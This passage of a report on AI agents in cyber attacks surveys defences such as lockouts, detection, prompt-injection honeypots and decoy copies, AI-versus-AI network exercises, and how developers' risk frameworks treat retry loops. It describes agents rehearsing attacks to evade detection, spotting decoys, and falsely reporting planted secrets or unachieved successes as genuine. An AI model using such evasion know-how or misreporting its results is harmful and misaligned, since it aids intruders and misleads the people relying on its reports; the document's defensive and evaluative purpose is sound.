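None of these measures applies to an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. The provider has no account to close and cannot run a classifier or monitor, and the attacker controls the tools and the network. A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse, but DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none of the hacking puzzles and solved most of them. For tasks of that difficulty, restrictions on hosted models mostly inconvenience attackers who have not yet switched to open-weight models.

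The case for restrictions is stronger for the most capable models. Cybench consists of old puzzles, and a model that scores well on it may not be able to break into a hardened network like Zero Energy. Anthropic argues that restricting its best models gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities elsewhere. This advantage is temporary because open-weight models keep improving.

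Anthropic's jailbreak scale takes into account what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same output would get the lowest rating, because ordinary scanners detect it.

The value of the extra time depends on how quickly defenders can use it. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, but that a serious flaw took about two weeks to patch on average. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

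## Defences on the systems under attack

Defenders control the system that an attacker's model has to break into, so they can disrupt the loop even when the attacker runs an open-weight model with no safeguards. Lockouts and blocks reduce the number of tries. Detection does the same once someone acts on an alert, and each failed try is another chance to raise one. Decoys make a worthless result look like a success to the verifier. Patching removes the flaw, so an exploit the attacker debugged on an older copy no longer works on the real target.

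### Limits on tries

If an agent succeeds on one try in ten, a lockout after three failures cuts its chance of succeeding within 20 tries from 88% to 27%. A rate limit only slows the tries down, so an attacker who can wait still has an 88% chance. But a limit of one try per hour spreads the 20 tries over most of a day, which gives the defenders more time to notice.

Both measures usually count failures per account or network address, so an attacker who switches to another one starts again from zero. Failed exploits are also harder to count than failed logins, because a program under attack often can't distinguish a broken exploit from an ordinary bad request. Strict limits also lock out employees who forget their passwords.

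### Failures as evidence

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI let frontier models attack a staging copy of its own cloud research platform and tested how visible the agents' activity was. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. They found a five-step route that let one user get into others' work. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150.

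The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI does not say whether those alerts covered the five-step route or would have come early enough to stop it.

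The target sees the loop as repeated attempts. Like closing accounts, detecting these attempts works best against agents that fail often. For example, if a job has ten steps and each failed try has a 5% chance of triggering a response that ends the attack, an agent that fails several times at each step is less likely to finish than one that rarely fails.

| Chance of success per try | Failed tries needed on average, if nobody responds | Chance of finishing the job |
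|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 2% |
| 70% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 97% |

The last row could describe a very strong model, or a weaker one that has already debugged its attack on an accurate copy of the target. Rehearsal therefore reduces the number of tries needed on the real system and also hides most of the evidence of the attack. The calculation leaves out alerts caused by successful steps, such as copying a large amount of data, and rehearsal does much less to hide those.

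### Attacks against active defenders

An alert helps only if someone responds in time. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks, first with no defender and then with an AI agent defending them. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, and it had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and administrator passwords.

| Network | Defender | Length of attack | Computers fully controlled |
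|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Health provider and government agency | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16 |
| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |
| Health provider and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |

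On the second network, the Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and had blocked the attacker's address on the exposed machines 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block and partly succeeded through a remote-access service, but it never found a working password.

alias2-mini got the same result there while doing much of its work in the wrong place. It put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attack failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. However, the undefended attacker had faced the same obstacles and eventually took over everything. Its first session, which was about as long as the one against alias2-mini, had captured only three computers. The existing limits seem to have bought a lot of time, but they would not necessarily have held.

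On the company network, the Opus defender changed the users' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found the new passwords in its records. The defender still made the attack take three times as long. The attacker also captured 6 computers instead of 11, but this is weaker evidence that the defender helped, because another undefended run also ended with 6 after some workstations crashed.

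alias2-mini noticed the attacker on this network in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus. It didn't change the exposed passwords, though, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. Its early warning made almost no difference to the outcome.

Each defended row is a single run, and most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security AI company, or for the firm that supplied the networks. The results show that an active defender can stop an agent of this strength, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. Opus 4.6 is also much weaker at hacking than the models that solved Zero Energy, which had nobody responding to alerts.

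### The first decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, so any visit to it is suspicious. In 2024, researchers began building honeypots for attackers that read and act on text. Mantis, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, hid instructions to the attacking model inside decoy services, a technique called prompt injection. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) explains that these instructions manipulated the agent into sabotaging itself or, in an active mode, compromising the attacker's own machine. Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research ran a honeypot on the open internet and used hidden instructions and response times to identify AI agents among its visitors.

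In 2025, "Cloak, Honey, Trap", by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, presented defences that use fake credentials and trap loops to exploit language models' biases and limited memory, mostly without prompt injection. According to *Rouxii* (2026), the developers reported a 100% success rate in protecting eleven machines built for hacking contests.

These results may not carry over to current agents. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models and build scaffolds to resist prompt injection. Several decoys from 2026 rely instead on fake pages, files and keys that would also fool a person.

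### Decoys beside the real target

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed a decoy page next to a page with a real flaw. A language model wrote the decoy's replies and made them more promising as the attacking agent kept probing. The decoy then requested the agent's API key, the credential it uses to call its model. A captured key is evidence about the attacker and might help the model's provider find the attacker's account.

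The evaluation of AgentTrap, a decoy, covered eight hacking agents, with two models each and three runs per combination. Without the decoy, the agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%), and with it they did so in 38 (79.2%). Most of the reduction came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, mainly when they ran on the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The same two agents gave away their API keys in nine runs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 never gave away their keys, and they failed to exploit the real flaw in 2 of 18 runs with the decoy and 1 of 18 without it.

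A decoy of this sort protects the target only while the agent chooses it over the real flaw. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small local model ignored every decoy in both of its test runs with decoys. It found a real access key that the system was leaking and used it to copy the protected records.

Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one that triggered an alarm when used. The experiment also included a version that only removed the leak, to find out how much the fake key added. An even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, made 20 attempts at each version.

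| Version | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the leak provided all the prevention, and the fake key added detection. Detection can still matter a great deal if the system has other flaws, because the attacker loses access before finding them. In a separate test, a login to a honeypot led the system to refuse the attacker's next request about 0.3 seconds later, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

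Decoys meant for AI attackers can also catch harmless AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used the fake one it had found, and the system cut it off. Honeypots rest on the assumption that honest users never touch the bait, which may become less true as companies give agents more routine work. Ghifiardi recommends temporary blocks that affect only one client.

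### Sending the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that doesn't need the agent to keep preferring the bait. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a web application's code, predicts where attackers will strike and plans fake pages and credentials. Planning typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application. If a visitor touches a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

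The researchers tested the defence against Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent attacked every application once with the defence and once without it.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with defence | Attack worked only on the copy |
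|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The 40 tasks produced only 31 valid defended runs for ARTEX. Even so, the reduction is far larger than AgentTrap's, and it held on tasks the researchers had not used to design the defence. The result for Opus 4.8 is less independent because the planning instructions drew on observations of the same model attacking the same tasks.

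ARTEX's loop often worked in these runs, but on the wrong system. It found a flaw, built an exploit and confirmed that it worked, but the defender had in effect diverted the attack to a practice copy. The verifier also failed in a simpler way, by accepting planted secrets as genuine. Across 120 tasks with decoys, including a version with extra defences, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times, and in 20 of those cases it had no working exploit.

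The copy could also help an attacker who realises what has happened. In the experiment, the router could always link requests from the same visitor, but a real attacker might reconnect under a new identity with an exploit it had already debugged on the copy. The router could still catch the first attack if that attack targeted a predicted place, but the plans named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 cases. In the other cases, the router depended on the agent first touching a decoy or attacking another predicted place, which an attacker who already knew where to strike would have no reason to do.

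Roh and colleagues did not test ordinary blocking, so it also isn't clear how much the decoys add to it. In one run, ARTEX requested a nonexistent page 31,409 times before it opened a decoy and the router redirected it. A simple limit on failed requests would have caught it much sooner.

### How well agents notice decoys

An agent's ability to spot a honeypot depends heavily on its instructions. *Say Shibboleth* reports that Rouxii, a hacking agent built to recognise deception, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, compared with 19% without them. An attacker can easily add these clues to a prompt, but they concern publicly available honeypot software and may help less against a faithful copy of the target's own application.

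An attacking agent can benefit from suspecting a honeypot even when it isn't certain. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker a limited budget and a mixture of real machines and honeypots. When the agent suspected a honeypot, it could continue or move on, and this policy helped it use its budget effectively. However, the agent may also abandon some real machines that look suspicious.

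An agent that notices one decoy can still fall for another. In ten of its reports, ARTEX called something a decoy or a trap, but in five of those it still presented another planted value as genuine. In one, it rejected a fake password because the login failed, then accepted a fake key from the same file, apparently without a similar check.

Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys, so it seems much harder to fool in this way. The defence still greatly reduced its successes. A decoy that has to convince the agent becomes less effective as models improve, but one that the agent only has to touch can work even if the agent recognises it a moment later.

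### Patching before the exploit is ready

Patching can stop an attacker, no matter how many attempts they make, if it removes every usable flaw. But a published fix reveals to attackers where the old flaw was. The agents in ExploitBench started with that information, so an organisation that installs a fix late may be in more danger than it was before the fix was released.

The fix also has to reach every copy of the software. In another *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* test, one defending agent protected only one of ten web servers that shared a flaw. The attacker used the other nine and captured 18 of 30 flags, compared with 20 when there was no defender. Defenders with control of every machine kept the attacker from capturing any flags, but did so by making all the servers unreachable, which would also have shut out the company's own users.

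Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Serious flaws found through Project Glasswing took two weeks to patch on average. GPT-6.2 Astra usually solved Zero Energy in less than a day, so a delay that long would leave time for many attempts.

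The centre's first priority is to reduce how many systems attackers can reach from the internet, for example by putting them behind a company login. For systems that remain exposed, it asks whether the organisation knows what they are, maintains them fast enough, can detect suspicious activity, and can isolate and recover them. It thinks the latest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks, especially those without basic protections, but that such attacks would probably be detectable. It expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

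In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the agent that attacked the technology company's undefended network took control of 11 computers without exploiting any software flaws. It used default and reused passwords and the company's own administrative tools, so faster patching would not have stopped it.

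## How risk assessments count the loop

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually writes a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, how, and what stops them today. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends updating threat models as attack methods and the balance between attackers and defenders change. It also tells companies to look for bottlenecks, the steps of an attack where AI could help most. Debugging used to be a bottleneck for anyone who could not program well.

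### What an attacker still needs

An attacker whose agent does the debugging needs far less programming skill, but still needs a target, a way to reach it, money for computing, and infrastructure such as servers and accounts. They also have to tolerate failed attempts, which can expose them on a live system. Where success is hard to check, they need someone who can judge the result.

Suppose 1,000 groups want to do a job that requires a custom program. Of these, 300 have the money and infrastructure, 100 of the 300 can also reach a target, and only 5 of the 100 include someone who can debug the program. Without AI, 5 groups can do the job. If an agent gets the program working for 60% of the other 95, the number rises to 62. Even a perfect agent could not raise it above 100, because the remaining groups lack money, infrastructure or access to a target. If only 6 of the 300 could reach a target,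 and 5 of those could already debug the program, the agent would add at most one group.

The five expert groups benefit too. If debugging takes 40 of the 50 hours they spend on each job, handing it to an agent lets them do five times as many jobs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, counts both effects as cyber risk: lower barriers to entry, and greater impact from operations that were already possible.

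The example probably exaggerates the number of newcomers, since groups with money and access are also more likely to have programmers. But skill is becoming a worse guide to who is dangerous. When Anthropic analyzed malicious users, it found that they were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations, and that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk actors had become less reliable.

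### The companies' thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The documents differ in how much human involvement they allow for.

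| Framework | Threshold | Words on human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical (cyber) | "without human intervention", or "given only a high level desired goal" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 2 (cyber) | Helps small organisations by "removing existing bottlenecks" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
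| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Cyber uplift level 1 | None |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at High, the next level down, and also during development for models at Critical.

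In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had rated Critical. It explained the rating as the ability to do such work "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention". The agent in the 2025 espionage campaign worked alone for hours but needed a person for a few decisions. If an agent like that could attack hardened systems, it would fit the looser wording but arguably not the stricter one. Tier 2 could still cover it, because a model can remove a bottleneck while a person stays in charge.

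Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyber offence, which Anthropic handles in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with its own tiers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the hacking results under their own heading. The threshold for novel weapons is closest to the reasoning in the example above. It depends on whether a well-funded team with the model could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

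OpenAI's tiers for biological and chemical risk include troubleshooting, which is close to debugging, while its cyber tiers have no comparable step for repair. A Tier 1 model may troubleshoot common failures, and a Tier 2 model gives novices help that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". One way for a model to reach Tier 3 is to complete the whole engineering cycle with tools and equipment, without human intervention.

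Google considers only whether a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm, so a repair loop can count whether or not a person supervises it. This standard is harder to test than OpenAI's because an evaluator has to estimate added harm rather than observe whether a person stepped in.

The result also depends on what the assessor compares the model with. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's Tier 2 for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold gives the best models of 2023 as an example of one. With a fixed baseline, small improvements in repair add up, so assessors can notice them even when each model is only slightly better than the last. When Google decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can do. A model could therefore cross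 the threshold and still add little risk in Google's view if a rival model with weaker safeguards already offers the same help.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promises to extend its Preparedness Framework so that it brings together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. Axios calls this a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

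### When a verifier replaces an expert

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks shows why a verifier matters to a risk assessment. One of its four scores, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Anthropic lowers this score if only some of the outputs work and it takes an expert to identify the ones that do, because the attacker "still has to supply the expert judgment".

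Suppose a jailbroken model writes attack programs, and one in 20 works. A novice who picks one at random has a 5% chance of getting a working program. If an agent can run each program and reliably tell whether it worked, the chance of finding at least one that works in 20 independent tries is 64%. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, but the novice no longer needs an expert to identify a working program. By the reasoning behind the scale, the capability gain should be higher when the attacker can test programs this way.

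However, the verifier has to be accurate. If it also accepts 5% of the programs that don't work, only about half of the programs it accepts will work, and the attacker will again need some expert judgement. The state-backed group in the 2025 campaign needed such judgement because its operators had to check Claude's claims themselves.

Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise that level, but not lower it, to account for rare but serious successes. They might raise it for a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that found the flaw is unreliable. That makes sense when the attacker can retry, because one verified success may be enough.

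### What evaluators are advised to do

A model can look safe in a capability test because the testers used it badly. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, and even basic steps are easy to miss. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked techniques such as best-of-N, which takes several attempts and keeps the best. It thought the risk of greatly underestimating capabilities was low and began tracking such gaps.

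AISI found that hacking scores rise with the token budget, so it recommends reporting a curve of capability against compute instead of a single score. It also advises finding where the curve levels off, and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. This would help show whether a low score reflects a weak model or too small a token budget. Testing at such budgets can be expensive. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to get further than earlier models. AISI is therefore working on ways to forecast such results from cheaper runs.

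A curve is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also describes the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than four times as high on Cybench with Co-RedTeam as with no scaffold, so readers could infer little about one setup from a curve measured in the other. Google tries to use scaffolding and compute that suit each threat, so that it tests the systems people are likely to build with the model. It also warns that other actors may put much more effort into elicitation than the assessor does.

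OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds improve after release. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

Wei and colleagues propose setting a fixed compute budget to match an attacker's resources, then testing how much the agent can improve within it. They count compute for preparing the agent separately from compute for the attack, because an attacker who gets only one try at the target can still prepare extensively. They exclude help from outside sources or stronger models because it would obscure how much of the risk came from the model under test. Real attackers can use such help, so this rule is better for measuring a model's contribution than for predicting an attack.

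### European and American practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code's safety chapter into sample commitments, though METR warns that the draft may not match the code fully. The draft commits a developer to use state-of-the-art elicitation, include safety margins, and give outside evaluators access to model versions with minimal safeguards. It also calls for a lighter round of tests before the developer gives a model new tools. Retesting at that point is sensible because a model that gains the ability to run code may become much more capable without any change to its parameters.

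The code leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. METR's sample cyber tier covers models that can carry out damaging attacks at no more than the cost of human experts. A model reaches the tier if it can succeed half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.

Whether a model crosses a threshold like METR's eight-hour line can depend on its token budget. In the Lyptus study, giving GPT-5.3 Codex a larger budget to retry the tasks it had failed raised its 50% horizon from well below that line to above it.

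American government testers have allowed retries since at least 2024. According to Wei and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies, the US and British AI safety institutes gave OpenAI's o1 ten attempts per task and up to 100 rounds of interaction in a joint pre-release test. OpenAI calculated results over 12 attempts for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these tests let the agent refine its prompts, train on its own successes or redesign its scaffold. They also show only what testers did and don't establish a rule that developers must follow.

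American law could still give developers a reason to consider such changes. Wei and colleagues note that courts may expect a developer to foresee how people will modify its model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have explicitly covered some modified versions, up to a set amount of further training. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

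### How realistic the tests should be

Evaluators who allow huge budgets, unlimited resets and a perfect verifier may be measuring an unrealistic attacker, since real targets often can't be reset. Wei and colleagues partly address this problem by allowing only one attempt at targets that can't be reset.

In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported OpenAI's warning that models able to work alone for longer were making brute-force attacks possible. Briefly's summary of the story, *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, includes the remark that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". That now looks too confident, because the operators of the Australian Medicare website did not notice an agent running commands on their server, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had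 days to work. But neither case involved a well-staffed team watching at the time, so the remark may still hold for the best-defended networks.

Overestimating the risk also has downsides. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause users, including defenders, more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. It also estimates that the monitoring it added to its research this summer uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

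On budgets, AISI replies that the cost per token keeps falling, so an attack that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. Some attackers can already pay a lot. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware brings in more than a billion dollars a year. Attackers can't buy a second try at a locked account, but they can pay to practice on a copy of the target.

Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by choosing more targets. An agent that gets one try at each of 1,000 organisations and succeeds 1% of the time will break into ten of them on average. The ban on retries protects any one organisation very well but does much less for the group. This matters more for criminals who don't care whom they rob than for a spy who needs one particular network.

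The perfect verifier is harder to defend as a general assumption, because the agents in Yu and colleagues' audit often claimed successes they had not achieved. An evaluator can fairly tell the agent when it has succeeded if a real attacker would also know, for example by seeing whether a program opens a protected file. If success means staying unnoticed or finding the one valuable document on a network, the evaluator should make the agent judge for itself.

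A single test setting can't represent all of these attackers. For debugging on the attacker's own machine, the relevant figure is the success rate over many tries with resets. For an attack on a live network, it is the success rate on one attempt, after as much rehearsal as the attacker could manage and with defenders who respond. An assessment that gives only one of these figures could overstate or understate the risk.
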